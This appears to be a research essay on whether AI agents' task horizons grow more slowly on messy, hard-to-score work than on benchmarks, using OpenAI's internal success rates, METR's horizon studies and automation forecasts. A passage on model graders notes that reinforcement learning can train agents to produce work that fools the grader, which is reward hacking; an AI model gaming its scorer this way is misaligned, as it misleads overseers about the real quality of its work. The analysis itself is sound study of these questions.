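| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
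| Writing code that runs and serves finished models | 25% |

This order doesn't match messiness very well. Code for running models is at the bottom, although a program can test whether it works and how fast it is. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives success rates for broader categories from August to October. Communication has the highest, at 69%, even though the quality of a message is largely a matter of opinion. Analysis follows at 58%, and building research infrastructure is at 43%.

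Differences in task length may explain much of the spread. On the illustrative curve, an agent that passes 79% of short monitoring jobs would pass 25% of jobs 16 times as long, even with no messiness penalty. A person could easily take 15 minutes to check on a training run and four hours, 16 times as long, to change the serving code. Finding a messiness penalty here would require OpenAI to publish success rates broken down by both kind of work and task length.

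The figures also include very little of the work that requires the most judgment. OpenAI sorted its agents' output using Epoch AI's list of research activities, which runs from deciding what to work on to communicating the results. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the output, according to OpenAI's September report, and people still set the research priorities.

### Sixteen minutes at OpenAI, nine at Google

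Naam, a futurist and science-fiction author, estimates how long a task can be before agents' success rate falls below 80%. In the latest data, he puts this 80% horizon at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about 9 minutes at Google. The Google figure comes from a chart that Google DeepMind published with its Gemini 4 Argon model. The chart resembles OpenAI's but covers only one period, so it can't show whether Google's agents are catching up on real work.

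The 16-minute figure is higher than OpenAI's data alone would give because Naam raised it to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for errors in the agents' tools. He says the adjustment doesn't change his overall conclusions much.

He compares these horizons with what one would expect from benchmarks. METR hasn't measured the newest models' 80% horizons directly, so he estimates them from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Among the models METR tested, the 80% horizon doubled with about every five points on the index. Extending that trend to newer models gives horizons of roughly nine hours, 33 times OpenAI's internal figure, and six hours, 41 times Google's. The original AI 2027 scenario, a forecast of very fast AI progress published in 2025, overshoots by a factor of more than 100.

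The extrapolation accounts for only a small part of these gaps. On METR's chart, Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from early 2026, has an 80% horizon of four hours. That is still 15 times as long as Naam's figure for OpenAI and 27 times his figure for Google, even though both companies were using newer models.

Who does the work matters more. METR times people who are new to a task, while OpenAI's and Google's researchers know their own code, and Naam accepts that this difference could be as much as tenfold. If the companies' time estimates refer to insiders, dividing the 33-fold and 41-fold gaps by 10 leaves gaps of about threefold and fourfold. With the horizon doubling every 3.6 to 4 months, that would reduce the implied delay from 18 to 21 months to only six to eight.

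Naam recognises that steady doubling would soon close even a 100-fold gap, so his case depends on the growth rate. He argues that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than an extrapolation of METR's chart. His argument is a version of the separate-bottleneck reading, in which the horizon factor grows over time.

The argument is part of a larger one about whether AI that improves AI could cause runaway acceleration. In a September essay, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam estimated that the self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. He added that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he might be doing so too.

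### The same figures give three doubling times

OpenAI published two success rates for each month, which are enough to draw a curve if we assume it is logistic, like METR's. We place the two-to-four-hour group at 2.8 hours and the four-to-eight-hour group at 5.7 hours, their midpoints on a logarithmic scale. The curve through both points gives a time horizon for any success rate. The results below are calculated from rounded percentages, and the 80% horizons are a long extrapolation because they are at most about a tenth as long as the shorter group's tasks.

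| Success rate | Horizon in March | Horizon in October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 94 min | 339 min | 3.8 months |
| 50% | 51 min | 133 min | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 min | 16 min | 19 months |

Measured by the 35% horizon, agents appear to be improving on messy research work about as fast as on clean tasks. Their improvement appears slower at the 50% horizon, and at the 80% horizon it appears to have almost stopped.

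The rows differ because the curve became flatter. Halving the length of a task doubled the odds that an agent would succeed in March, but raised them by only 58% in October. Agents improved a great deal on long tasks, but the curves imply that their success on 15-minute tasks rose only from 77% to 81%. If the curve had kept its March slope while the 50% horizon grew to 133 minutes, success on 15-minute tasks would have reached 90%, and the 80% horizon would be about 33 minutes instead of 16.

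Benchmarks show no similar split. Kwa and colleagues found almost identical doubling times for the 50% and 80% horizons, 212 and 213 days. Since then, the capabilities index has risen by 14 points a year in Epoch AI's version and by 16.4 in OpenAI's internal version, according to TechRadar. At five points per doubling, the 80% horizon on clean tasks should double every 3.7 to 4.3 months, so after seven months it would be 3.1 to 3.8 times as long. On the fitted curve, the internal 80% horizon grew by a factor of only 1.3, so its shortfall against the benchmarks would have more than doubled, which is the widening gap Naam describes.

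The comparison is different at a 50% success rate. METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 in February was about 14 times OpenAI's internal horizon in March. METR's latest estimate, about a working week, is 18 times the internal horizon in October. The confidence intervals are so wide that the ratio may not have changed. Both ratios are also close to the difference that knowing the code can make.

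The 80% row is uncertain, though, because OpenAI's figures are rounded to whole percentages. Rounding alone could put the 80% horizon anywhere from 9 to 17 minutes in March and from 13 to 21 in October, so it could have more than doubled in seven months or shrunk. The 50% horizon is less sensitive to rounding, with a doubling time of about four to six months. Sampling error adds more uncertainty. In a group of 50 sessions, the smallest that OpenAI showed on its September chart, a success rate of 23% would have a margin of error of about 12 points either way.

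### If agents failed at a constant rate

A flattening curve would be a surprise on one simple account of why agents fail at long tasks. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposes that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, measured in the time a person would take. Its success rate then decays with length in the way a radioactive sample decays with time:

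$$p_{\text{success}} = 2^{-t/h}$$

The 50% horizon, *h*, acts as the agent's half-life, so doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a half-life of one day has a 50% chance of completing Monday's work and a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

The reasoning is the same as in the earlier model of independent steps, and it holds only if agents seldom recover from their mistakes. Ord drew these curves over METR's results for six agents and judged by eye, without a formal statistical test, that they fit about as well as METR's logistic curves, though they have one adjustable number instead of two. He says it is unknown whether the pattern holds for other sets of tasks.

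In this model, the 80% horizon is always 0.32 times the 50% horizon, because ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) = 0.322. The 90% horizon is about a seventh of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth. If training halves the failure rate, all of these horizons double, so the 80% horizon cannot stay the same while the 50% horizon more than doubles.

METR's original figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet are fairly close to the model, with horizons of 59 minutes at 50% success and 15 minutes at 80%, a ratio of 0.25. The logistic curve through OpenAI's data has the same ratio in March, but the ratio falls to 0.12 by October.

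OpenAI's figures conflict with the constant-failure-rate model even without curve-fitting. Four-to-eight-hour tasks are twice as long as two-to-four-hour ones, so under the model, the success rate on them should be the square of the rate on the shorter group. That predicts 5% in March and 21% in October, but the actual rates were 13% and 35%. Agents do better on long tasks than the model predicts from their results on shorter ones. They also do worse than it predicts on very short tasks. Given the 46% success rate at 2.8 hours, the model would put the 80% horizon at about 49 minutes, three times Naam's adjusted figure.

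Ord describes one way this could happen. If some tasks carry a higher risk per minute than others, the average success rate falls more slowly with task length than his formula predicts. The risky tasks lower the success rate even when they are short, and most successes on long tasks come from safer work. OpenAI's tasks are probably a mixture like this, since success was 79% for monitoring and 25% for serving code. A slower decline could also mean that agents fix some of their own errors. Ord raises the same two possibilities for people. Their success rate on METR's tasks was about 50% at an hour and a half and still above 20% at 12 hours, where a constant failure rate would give about 6%.

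His formula can be extended to allow for this by raising *t*/*h* to a power *k*:

$$p_{\text{success}} = 2^{-(t/h)^{k}}$$

When *k* is 1, the curve is Ord's model, and a smaller *k* makes success decline more gently as tasks get longer. Fitting the curve to OpenAI's two groups gives a *k* of 0.47 in March and 0.44 in October, so by this measure its shape barely changed. The 50% horizon rises from 35 minutes to 131 minutes, doubling every 3.7 months. The 80% horizon rises from 3 minutes to 10 minutes, doubling every 4.3 months, which is as fast as the benchmark trend.

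The slowdown at 80% therefore depends on the choice of curve as well as on rounding. Both curves pass exactly through OpenAI's published figures, but they differ on short tasks. For a 15-minute task in March, the logistic curve gives a success rate of 77% and the other curve gives 63%. Monthly success rates for tasks under an hour would show which is closer. Naam had data from OpenAI's chart on more than the two published groups, and his finding of slow growth since June favours the logistic curve. But four months is a short time to measure a trend, and OpenAI has changed both its agents and its method of counting during the year.

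### Requests that no agent could complete

Agents fail some short tasks for reasons that better models won't fix. A researcher might ask for a result from a file that no longer exists, or write a request that even a colleague would misunderstand. Like the broken benchmark tasks discussed earlier, these requests limit the success rate, and an 80% horizon allows only one failure in five.

Suppose that 10% of requests were impossible in both March and October. Removing them and refitting the logistic curve gives an 80% horizon of 15 minutes in March and 26 minutes in October. The doubling time of the 80% horizon falls from 19 months to about 9, while that of the 50% horizon falls only from 5 months to 4.4. An unknown share of impossible requests could make the 80% horizon seem to grow at about half its true rate.

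Impossible requests are unlikely to explain the whole slowdown on the logistic curve. For the flattening to disappear, about a third of October's requests would have to be impossible and none of March's. Ambiguous requests are different, because working out what someone meant, or noticing the need to ask a question, is part of messy work. An adjustment that removes them all also removes some of the penalty it is supposed to measure.

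Errors in the estimated human times also flatten the curve. If the classifier labels an hour's work as 15 minutes, it puts a hard task in an easy group, which lowers that group's success rate. These errors would make the 80% horizon too short in every month, but they would slow its growth only if they became more common.

### What researchers chose to hand over

The tasks changed during the year. According to Infobae, OpenAI warned that part of the improvement may come from what its researchers chose to delegate. The tasks in a fixed benchmark stay the same, but here a change in the mix could account for a gain of any size. For example, if agents succeed at 60% of easier tasks and 10% of harder ones, increasing the share of easier tasks from 26% to 72% raises overall success from 23% to 46% with no improvement in the agents.

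A shift that large within a single length group seems unlikely, and the bias could easily be in the opposite direction. Agents' working time per researcher grew 11-fold between May and October, to 5.7 eight-hour days per calendar day. By mid-October, more than two thirds of researchers were running at least four agents at once. People who delegate that much have probably moved beyond tasks they knew agents could do, and may write each request less carefully. In September, OpenAI said its researchers were delegating longer and more high-level tasks. If the tasks also became harder for their length, agents improved faster than the success rates show.

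Researchers may also have been more careful to pick long tasks that suited the agent, since a failure on a long task wastes hours, while a short request takes little effort to try. That would raise success on long tasks and hold it down on short ones, flattening the curve without any change in how agents handle messiness. OpenAI could check this by giving its March agents a sample of October's requests.

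A recorded success also doesn't always mean the work was good. According to TechRadar, tasks that look finished can contain mistakes that take a person substantial effort to correct, so agents often need close supervision. If newer agents make errors that are harder to spot, an AI classifier could overstate their progress, as the AI judge did on freelance projects.

### Ideas, and a faster index at Anthropic

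OpenAI also asked its researchers where the main ideas behind two recent models came from. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, the pre-training researchers (who work on the first and largest stage of training) credited every central idea to people. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, Infobae reports that they described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One researcher credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was his own but only worked well after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring credited people with all the ideas they named for both models.

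This is a little evidence of progress on work messier than the tasks behind the success rates, but it comes from a few people's memories of two projects. The researchers also said that agents lack "research taste" and produce sloppy work that someone has to check before scaling it up. Even so, in a poll, 27 of 28 respondents preferred the latest internal model to a mid-career engineer equipped with a model from 2024.

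Anthropic hasn't published success rates like OpenAI's, but METR has investigated how much AI speeds up research there. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on the findings by the blogger thezvi, reports that Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before, with an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI's own contribution to research, although Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which higher spending and other inputs explain much of it.

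If METR is right, agents are getting enough real research done to matter, whatever their 80% horizon is. But METR measured the acceleration with an index of general capability, which can rise quickly while performance on messy tasks lags behind. Agents can also speed up research a great deal by doing only its cleaner parts. thezvi takes the findings to mean that no bottleneck prevents further acceleration, but outsiders can't check that claim because Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the individual bottlenecks.

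## Why might messy work improve more slowly, or not?

OpenAI's success rates fit both a flattening curve and a steady one, so forecasters can't tell from the trend so far whether agents will improve as fast on messy work as on clean tasks. They can also consider the causes people propose. Those who expect a separate bottleneck for messy work mostly point to how developers train agents, or to what agents don't know about a workplace. Others expect progress at the same rate because they think the abilities agents gain on clean tasks carry over to messy ones, or that developers can find ways to train agents on messy tasks.

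### Training needs a score

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent attempts the same task several times, such as trying to fix a bug eight times. A program runs the project's tests on each attempt and gives it a 1 for a pass or a 0 for a fail. Training then makes the model more likely to act as it did in the passing attempts and less likely to act as it did in the failing ones. Over many thousands of tasks, habits that tend to lead to a pass become more common.

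Kwa and colleagues think this kind of training may explain why horizons have grown faster since 2024. They expect further gains from it, but say the early gains could have been a one-time boost from the easiest improvements.

Training needs a huge number of scores, and people are slow to produce them. METR's maintainers took an average of 3.5 minutes to grade each solution to the internal issues discussed earlier, and contractors took 8 minutes. At the maintainers' pace, grading a million attempts would take one person about 29 years of full-time work.

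The score also has to reward the qualities people want from the work. The patch for cutting text around emoji passed every test, so a reward based on those tests would not have taught the agent to write better documentation. Other work takes too long to score. Newsroom America gives the example of choosing a new research direction, where months may pass before anyone knows whether the choice was good.

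Agents also learn less from tasks they nearly always fail. Common versions of reinforcement learning compare attempts at the same task, so the agent learns nothing when every attempt gets the same score. If an agent has a 50% chance of success, eight attempts all get the same score less than 1% of the time, but if it has a 5% chance, all eight fail 66% of the time. This problem fades as agents improve, so by itself it would slow progress on messy work only temporarily.

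### Did the recent speed-up reach messy work?

If training favours checkable tasks, progress on those tasks should have sped up most when developers began to rely heavily on reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for a speed-up in four measures of progress by fitting eight kinds of curve to earlier data and checking how well each predicted later results.

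Progress had sped up on three of the measures: Epoch AI's capabilities index, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. The best fit for these was one straight line for older models and a separate one for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Progress among reasoning models was two to three times as fast. At about the same time, developers also began giving models more computing power to answer each question, so reinforcement learning may not explain all of the speedup.

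Epoch AI cautions that these three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, which AI companies have targeted and where a program can easily check the answers. Progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks that are harder to verify.

The fourth measure, based on a set of machine-learning problems called WeirdML V2, showed no speed-up. Models get five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent training hasn't focused on such conditions. A program scores these problems too, so progress on automatically checkable tasks can fail to speed up if developers don't train for them. The five-submission limit also fits METR's definition of a resource-limited task, so this is a small piece of evidence that progress is slower on one kind of messiness. But WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which is too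 little to detect a change reliably.

If messy work had missed the speed-up entirely, the horizon factor would be growing fast. For example, if both horizons used to double every 7 months and only the clean one sped up, to every 3.5 months, the factor would more than triple each year. The human-graded results suggest a milder difference. In METR's maintainer study, the best guess was that the odds of a merge grew about four-fifths as fast as the odds of passing the tests. Scores on the Remote Labor Index also rose quickly.

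METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed has the same limitation as Epoch AI's three measures. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that the estimate applies to "well specified tasks". METR published the estimate in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), after spending 11 weeks studying the company's internal data and interviewing staff.

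The main evidence is Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's finding that scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to Infobae, METR warns that the index measures tasks that are easy to verify and may exaggerate improvement. METR also says that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison.

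Under the same-rate reading, progress on messy work at Anthropic should also have roughly doubled in speed, but the index can't show whether it did. METR saw other evidence, but says Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that the latest model made them about 12 times as productive. Their daily work presumably includes messy tasks, but METR considers their answers very weak evidence. thezvi adds that the case for an acceleration is much weaker without unreleased models, which outsiders can't test on messy tasks.

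METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, though it says this figure is very uncertain. AI help may speed up progress more on clean tasks if it is most useful for experiments with a clear score. But researchers could also use the time they save to find ways to train agents for messier work.

### Skills that carry over

Agents may also learn skills on clean tasks that they need on messy ones. The best-documented example is recovering from mistakes. GPT-4 had repeated failed actions, which o1 rarely did. In one debugging task that Kwa and colleagues describe, GPT-4 Turbo put a stray backslash in a Python file, tried many times to fix the problem and gave up. Claude 3.5 Sonnet put its code in the wrong place and made things worse with several failed edits, but eventually solved the problem by rewriting the whole file.

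Newer models also got better at interpreting loosely worded requests. One task asked for the tallest building in the world in 1972. In one run, GPT-4o considered only buildings completed that year, while o1-preview understood that older buildings counted too. Kwa and colleagues also saw large gains on tasks where agents had to defeat an opposing strategy, which is one of METR's messiness features. They chose these examples from tasks on which older models had done much worse, so we can't tell how common such gains are.

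In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd describes a similar argument about longer tasks. Many people expect that once AI has learned the general planning and error-correction skills needed for projects that take several weeks, it will also manage projects that take several months. If these skills carry over to longer work, they may also help with messier work, although that is a further assumption.

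But an agent can only recover from a mistake it notices. Kwa and colleagues describe a task in which agents had to use an unfamiliar programming interface. The instructions said where to find the documentation, but the agents typically guessed the commands and read the documentation only after an error. An agent that writes a report answering the wrong question gets no error message. Getting better at recovering from mistakes should therefore help much more on messy tasks that give clear feedback than on those that don't.

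Evaluators could test whether skills carry over from checkable work to messy work by giving the same human-graded tasks to models from before and after the shift to heavy reinforcement learning. If the skills carry over, progress on these tasks should have sped up at about the same time as progress on clean ones. If training mainly improves checkable work, progress on these tasks should have continued at its old pace. METR's maintainer study includes too few older models for this comparison, since only one of its five dates from before 2025.

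### Graders for work that tests can't check

Developers could also extend reinforcement learning by using another model instead of tests to score attempts. They would write a rubric, a list of specific criteria, and the model would grade each attempt against it. The criteria for the emoji function might be that the code uses the project's existing library function, the documentation covers unusual inputs and the agent wrote adequate tests. The reward would be the share of criteria met.

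A rubric makes unstated requirements explicit and gives partial credit, so agents can learn from attempts that nobody would accept yet. It also takes much less human time, since people write the criteria once and the model grades against them. But a rubric works only when people can describe good work in advance. Someone choosing a research direction may not know what a good answer looks like until they see one.

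Grading models already recognise some weak work, as the AI reviewers did in Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues' study of open-ended research. A model that can spot a poor experiment could provide useful rewards for designing better ones.

Training also rewards work that fools the grader. The AI judge tried on the Remote Labor Index passed almost three times as many of GPT-5.5's projects as human evaluators did. Even if it had passed every project the humans passed, about 65% of the projects it approved would have been ones they rejected. The Center for AI Safety designed this judge to measure progress, so a grader built for training might do better. Random grading errors would matter less than consistent ones, because they tend to cancel out over many attempts. If a grader consistently scored attractive pictures above accurate 3D models, agents would learn to produce attractive pictures.

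Developers could test whether such graders extend training to messy work by having people grade a sample of the agent's work throughout training, without using their scores as rewards. The agent is learning to do the work if the human scores rise along with the grading model's, but if only the model's scores rise, it is learning to get high scores from the grading model.

### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

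Missing context could hold agents back even with perfect training scores. Kwa and colleagues define context as information that experienced employees use but that the task description omits and most outside experts lack. For example, a software maintainer may guess the cause of a bug from similar past bugs. They also know where to look in the code and whether their organisation would prefer a quick patch or a thorough fix.

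METR designed its tasks to need little context, so agents' time horizons on them can grow without agents getting better at acquiring it. The people METR timed still spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of facts that models usually know already, such as how to set up port forwarding. Removing that time would shorten the tasks by a factor of less than 1.5, which is small compared with the gap on METR's internal issues, where contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers.

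The results by type of work at OpenAI may fit this explanation better than the one about training. Agents did worst at writing code that serves finished models. A program can largely check that code, but writing it probably depends heavily on knowing the company's own systems. Task length may also partly explain why agents did worst there.

Missing context is a separate reason for slower progress on messy work only if its effect grows with task length. It might, if longer projects depend more on past decisions and unwritten priorities. Suppose missing context makes a one-hour task as hard as a clean task 5 times as long, and a one-month task as hard as one 18 times as long, with the factor rising smoothly in between. Each doubling of the messy horizon would then require 1.25 doublings of the clean one. If the clean horizon doubled every 3.6 months, the messy one would double every 4.5 months.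 METR's four internal issues are too short to test whether the effect grows this way.

Kwa and colleagues also give a reason to expect the problem to ease. New employees often settle in and start to generate value after about a month, so an agent with a one-month horizon might acquire context in the same way. Going from a horizon of about 40 hours to 167, the number of working hours in a month, would take about two doublings, or seven to eight months at the recent pace. But they note that settling in can take from a few weeks to more than a year. Going from 40 hours to 2,000, about a working year, would take 20 to 23 months at the same pace.

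A long horizon might not be enough, though. An agent could in principle complete a month-long task without having to find out what a colleague wants, if the instructions contained everything it needed. Human employees learn by asking questions, having their work corrected and remembering the corrections. The agents that guessed at commands when the documentation was available would probably be slow to ask about an unwritten rule.

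Agents may cope better when the context is written down, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's test results on well-documented open-source projects suggested. If so, companies could reduce this part of the penalty by recording more of what their employees know, without waiting for better models.

An experiment could test whether agents' lack of context is lasting or something they can overcome. One copy of an agent would start work on a company's tasks with no preparation, a second would start with detailed notes from experienced staff, and a third would first spend a month working there and keeping its own notes. If the second did much better than the first, missing context would be an important part of the penalty. If the third nearly matched the second, agents would be able to acquire context themselves. Repeating the experiment with newer models would show whether they were getting better at acquiring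 it.

### Domains differ, but so do their growth rates

Naam objects that benchmark designers mostly choose tasks that a program can score, so even perfect measurements of those tasks could miss slow progress elsewhere. This selection can hide slower improvement on messy work, though it doesn't cause it. Kwa and colleagues note that automatic scoring limits the form of an answer, which makes tasks less open-ended and reduces the need for value judgments.

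In July 2025, METR used nine existing benchmarks, along with data on Tesla's self-driving software, to compare time horizons across different kinds of work.

| Domain | Time horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics contests and science questions | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Visual computer use | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Self-driving (Tesla) | Measured by a different method | About 20 months |

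The first two rows show that horizons can be very far apart and still grow at similar rates. METR put computer use about two years behind software and reasoning, which agrees with the delay formula.

The self-driving horizon grew by only 0.6 doublings a year, while a horizon that doubles every four months grows by three. If both were measured on the same scale, the ratio between them would grow about fivefold a year. Forecasters therefore have to measure growth separately in each domain. METR found no domain where progress was clearly slower than exponential.

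These differences between domains aren't messiness penalties. Computer use has a short horizon partly because agents have trouble with the controls. The OSWorld paper, which introduced one of the benchmarks METR used, traced 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. Clicking the right button can be hard for an agent even when the goal is clear and a program can check the result. Poor clicking may not fully explain the short horizons, since they were also short on WebArena, where agents can read a web page's structure as text.

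Self-driving is messier than software work in some respects, because traffic changes constantly and a mistake may be impossible to undo. But it also uses different models, training data and equipment than software agents do. Any of these differences could explain the slower growth. To isolate the effect of messiness, evaluators would have to compare clean and messy tasks within one domain, as METR did with its software tasks.

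METR expects real tasks to be harder than benchmark tasks in the same domain, partly because benchmark tasks are easy to score, which makes it easy to improve performance on them through reinforcement learning. It doesn't know whether the gap is a constant factor or a difference in growth rates. It also suspects that researchers tend to build benchmarks for domains where they expect progress soon. Its comparison of domains included few with short time horizons, so METR couldn't tell whether such domains usually catch up or stagnate.

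### One ability or two?

The strong correlation between models' success rates, about 0.73 in Kwa and colleagues' main results, could mean that a single ability underlies both clean and messy work. The formula that Epoch AI used for its mathematics index expresses the idea:

$$p_{\text{success}} = \sigma\big(a_j(\theta_i - b_j)\big)$$

Here *θ* is the ability of model *i*, *b* is the difficulty of question *j*, and *a* sets how sharply success on that question rises with ability. If the same ability determines success on all tasks, a messy task simply has a higher *b* than a clean task of the same length. As long as messiness adds the same amount of difficulty at every length, the horizon on messy tasks doubles as fast as on clean ones.

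The correlation is weaker support for this than it seems. Much of it comes from task length, because every model does better on short tasks than on long ones, and it falls to 0.38 once Kwa and colleagues account for length. Two separate abilities could also produce a high correlation if both improved over time, even at different speeds, because every model would still do best on short, clean tasks and worst on long, messy ones. If all the major developers trained mainly on checkable work, their models would tend to fail at the same messy tasks, which would raise the correlation further.

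A better test would compare models that have the same success rate on clean tasks but were trained differently, such as a large model with little reinforcement learning and a smaller model with a lot of it. If a single ability determines success on both clean and messy tasks, the two models should do about equally well on messy tasks in the same domain. If messy work depends on a second ability that reinforcement learning doesn't improve, the smaller model should do worse. Evaluators would need several such pairs, because any one pair could differ for other reasons. People would also have to grade the messy tasks.

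## What does each reading imply for forecasts of automation?

Under the same-rate reading, messiness delays automation by a fixed number of doublings, which often amounts to a year or two. Under the separate-bottleneck reading, each remaining doubling takes longer, so the delay grows with the number of doublings still needed.

### Why the rate usually matters more than the level

The delay formula also gives the wait until agents reach any target horizon, which is the number of doublings still needed times the doubling time. In the projection by Kwa and colleagues, the one-month target of 167 working hours is 257 times o1's 39-minute horizon, or eight doublings of 218 days each. Halving o1's horizon adds a ninth doubling, or 0.6 years, while making each of the original eight take twice as long adds 4.8 years.

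Halving the horizon delays a goal by the time one doubling takes, while halving the growth rate doubles the time remaining. The growth rate therefore matters less when the goal is close. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) names OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as one of the models that have reached a horizon of about a working week. A horizon of a month is two doublings beyond that. At 3.6 months per doubling, halving the horizon would add 3.6 months and halving the growth rate would add about 7.

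The o1 projection has already proved wrong because it assumed too slow a rate. Going from 39 minutes to a 40-hour week takes about six doublings, which would have taken until mid-2028 at 218 days each but took about two years. METR has changed its tasks since then, but even if the new ones overstate the horizon fourfold, the remaining four doublings would still have taken 2.4 years at the old pace. Kwa and colleagues had warned that most of their uncertainty came from future changes in the trend and from how well their tasks represent real work, but their published range for the one-month date included neither.

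### From 16 minutes to a working day

Agents are further from an eight-hour horizon on messy work. Naam puts the 80% horizon on OpenAI's internal work at about 16 minutes, so reaching eight hours would take a 30-fold increase, or 4.9 doublings. In the table, the count starts in October 2026.

| Doubling time | Source of the rate | Wait | Eight hours reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | METR's latest trend | 18 months | Spring 2028 |
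| 5 months | OpenAI's internal 50% horizon | 2 years | Late 2028 |
| 6.5 months | METR's full series since 2019 | 2.6 years | Mid-2029 |
| 19 months | OpenAI's internal 80% horizon, logistic curve | 7.8 years | Mid-2034 |

Each of these calculations assumes that one doubling time will hold for years, so the results are conditional and not forecasts. The two METR rates also come from METR's own tasks, so applying them to OpenAI's work already assumes the same-rate reading.

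The last row depends heavily on the choice of curve. The alternative curve fitted earlier to OpenAI's figures gives an 80% horizon of only 10 minutes, but that horizon doubles every 4.3 months and would reach eight hours in two years. The lower starting point adds about three months to the forecast, but the faster doubling shortens it by almost six years.

### How forecasters allow for the gap

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, has mostly treated the gap as a difference in level. It forecasts when AI will reach the "automated coder" milestone, at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Its original model estimates when METR's 80% horizon will be long enough for that. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) report in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the required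 horizon from three years to one year.

Such a long requirement allows for real engineering being harder than METR's tasks, and it adds a fixed delay to the forecast. In the same update, he lowered the requirement from three years to one and shortened his doubling time from 5.5 months to four. The lower requirement removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at the new rate. The faster rate brings the forecast forward by more than a year, because a one-year horizon (about 2,000 working hours) is nine doublings from Claude Mythos Preview's four-hour 80% horizon. Together with results from newly tested models, these changes moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028.

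The model's dates are even more sensitive to whether the doubling time changes. If the first of those nine doublings takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, all nine take 24 months; if each later one takes 10% more, they take 54 months. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), changing this assumption can move the AI Futures Project's date for an automated coder from 2028 to 2049. A bottleneck that got worse as tasks got longer would have the same effect as lengthening doublings.

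Nobody knows what horizon an automated coder needs, either. METR asks whether an AI with a three-year horizon could replace a person on a three-year project with normal feedback from a manager, or do the whole job alone. METR can't tell from its task suite because none of the tasks involve interacting with a person.

Partly for these reasons, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added a method based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. They subtract one from the uplift, so that no speed-up counts as zero, and assume that the remainder grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months for the remainder, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. On these estimates, the remainder has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings and puts the automated coder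 in May 2028.

This method can express either reading. Engineers' ordinary work includes its messy parts, so a constant penalty lowers today's uplift, while a growing one lengthens the doubling time. Estimates of uplift vary widely. A METR study found 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thinks is too low because developers who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Anthropic's employees reported an average of 4. With Kokotajlo's other numbers unchanged, an uplift of 1.04 moves the date to spring 2030 and an uplift of 4 moves it to autumn 2027. Doubling the doubling time would also move it to early 2030, so in this case uncertainty about today's uplift matters as much as uncertainty about the doubling time.

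METR's own model, published in February 2026, has a separate parameter for a slower rate. It doesn't use time horizons. The share of AI research tasks that AI can do, *f*, depends on effective compute *E*, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software:

$$f = \sigma\big(v\,(\ln E - \ln E_{\text{half}})\big)$$

Here *E*_half is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and *v* is how readily further gains lead to more automation. A fixed messiness penalty raises *E*_half, while a separate bottleneck lowers *v*. METR suggests that one could estimate *v* by correcting benchmark horizons for how they differ from real ones.

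At the rates METR assumes for early 2026, effective compute grows 13-fold a year. Suppose AI can do half the tasks and needs about 7 times as much effective compute to do 73% of them, which is towards the fast end of METR's range. If compute keeps growing at that rate, AI would be able to do 99% of the tasks in 3.6 years. Starting from a quarter of the tasks would add ten months. Starting from half but halving *v*, the speed at which automation rises with effective compute, would add 3.6 years.

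The full model also includes automation speeding up research and assumes that growth in computing power will slow after 2029. Its median date for 99% automation is in 2032. METR calls the inputs educated guesses, but slow automation alone would push the date past 2036 only if the bottleneck were so strong that going from 50% to 73% automation took more than a 37-fold gain in effective compute.

The AI Futures Project's latest forecast predicts much faster automation and comes closest to the same-rate reading. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, infer from METR's study of Anthropic that AI is now speeding up progress there by a factor of 1.7. In August, even their most aggressive distribution had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November. They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, which would let a company do without human researchers.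 They give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

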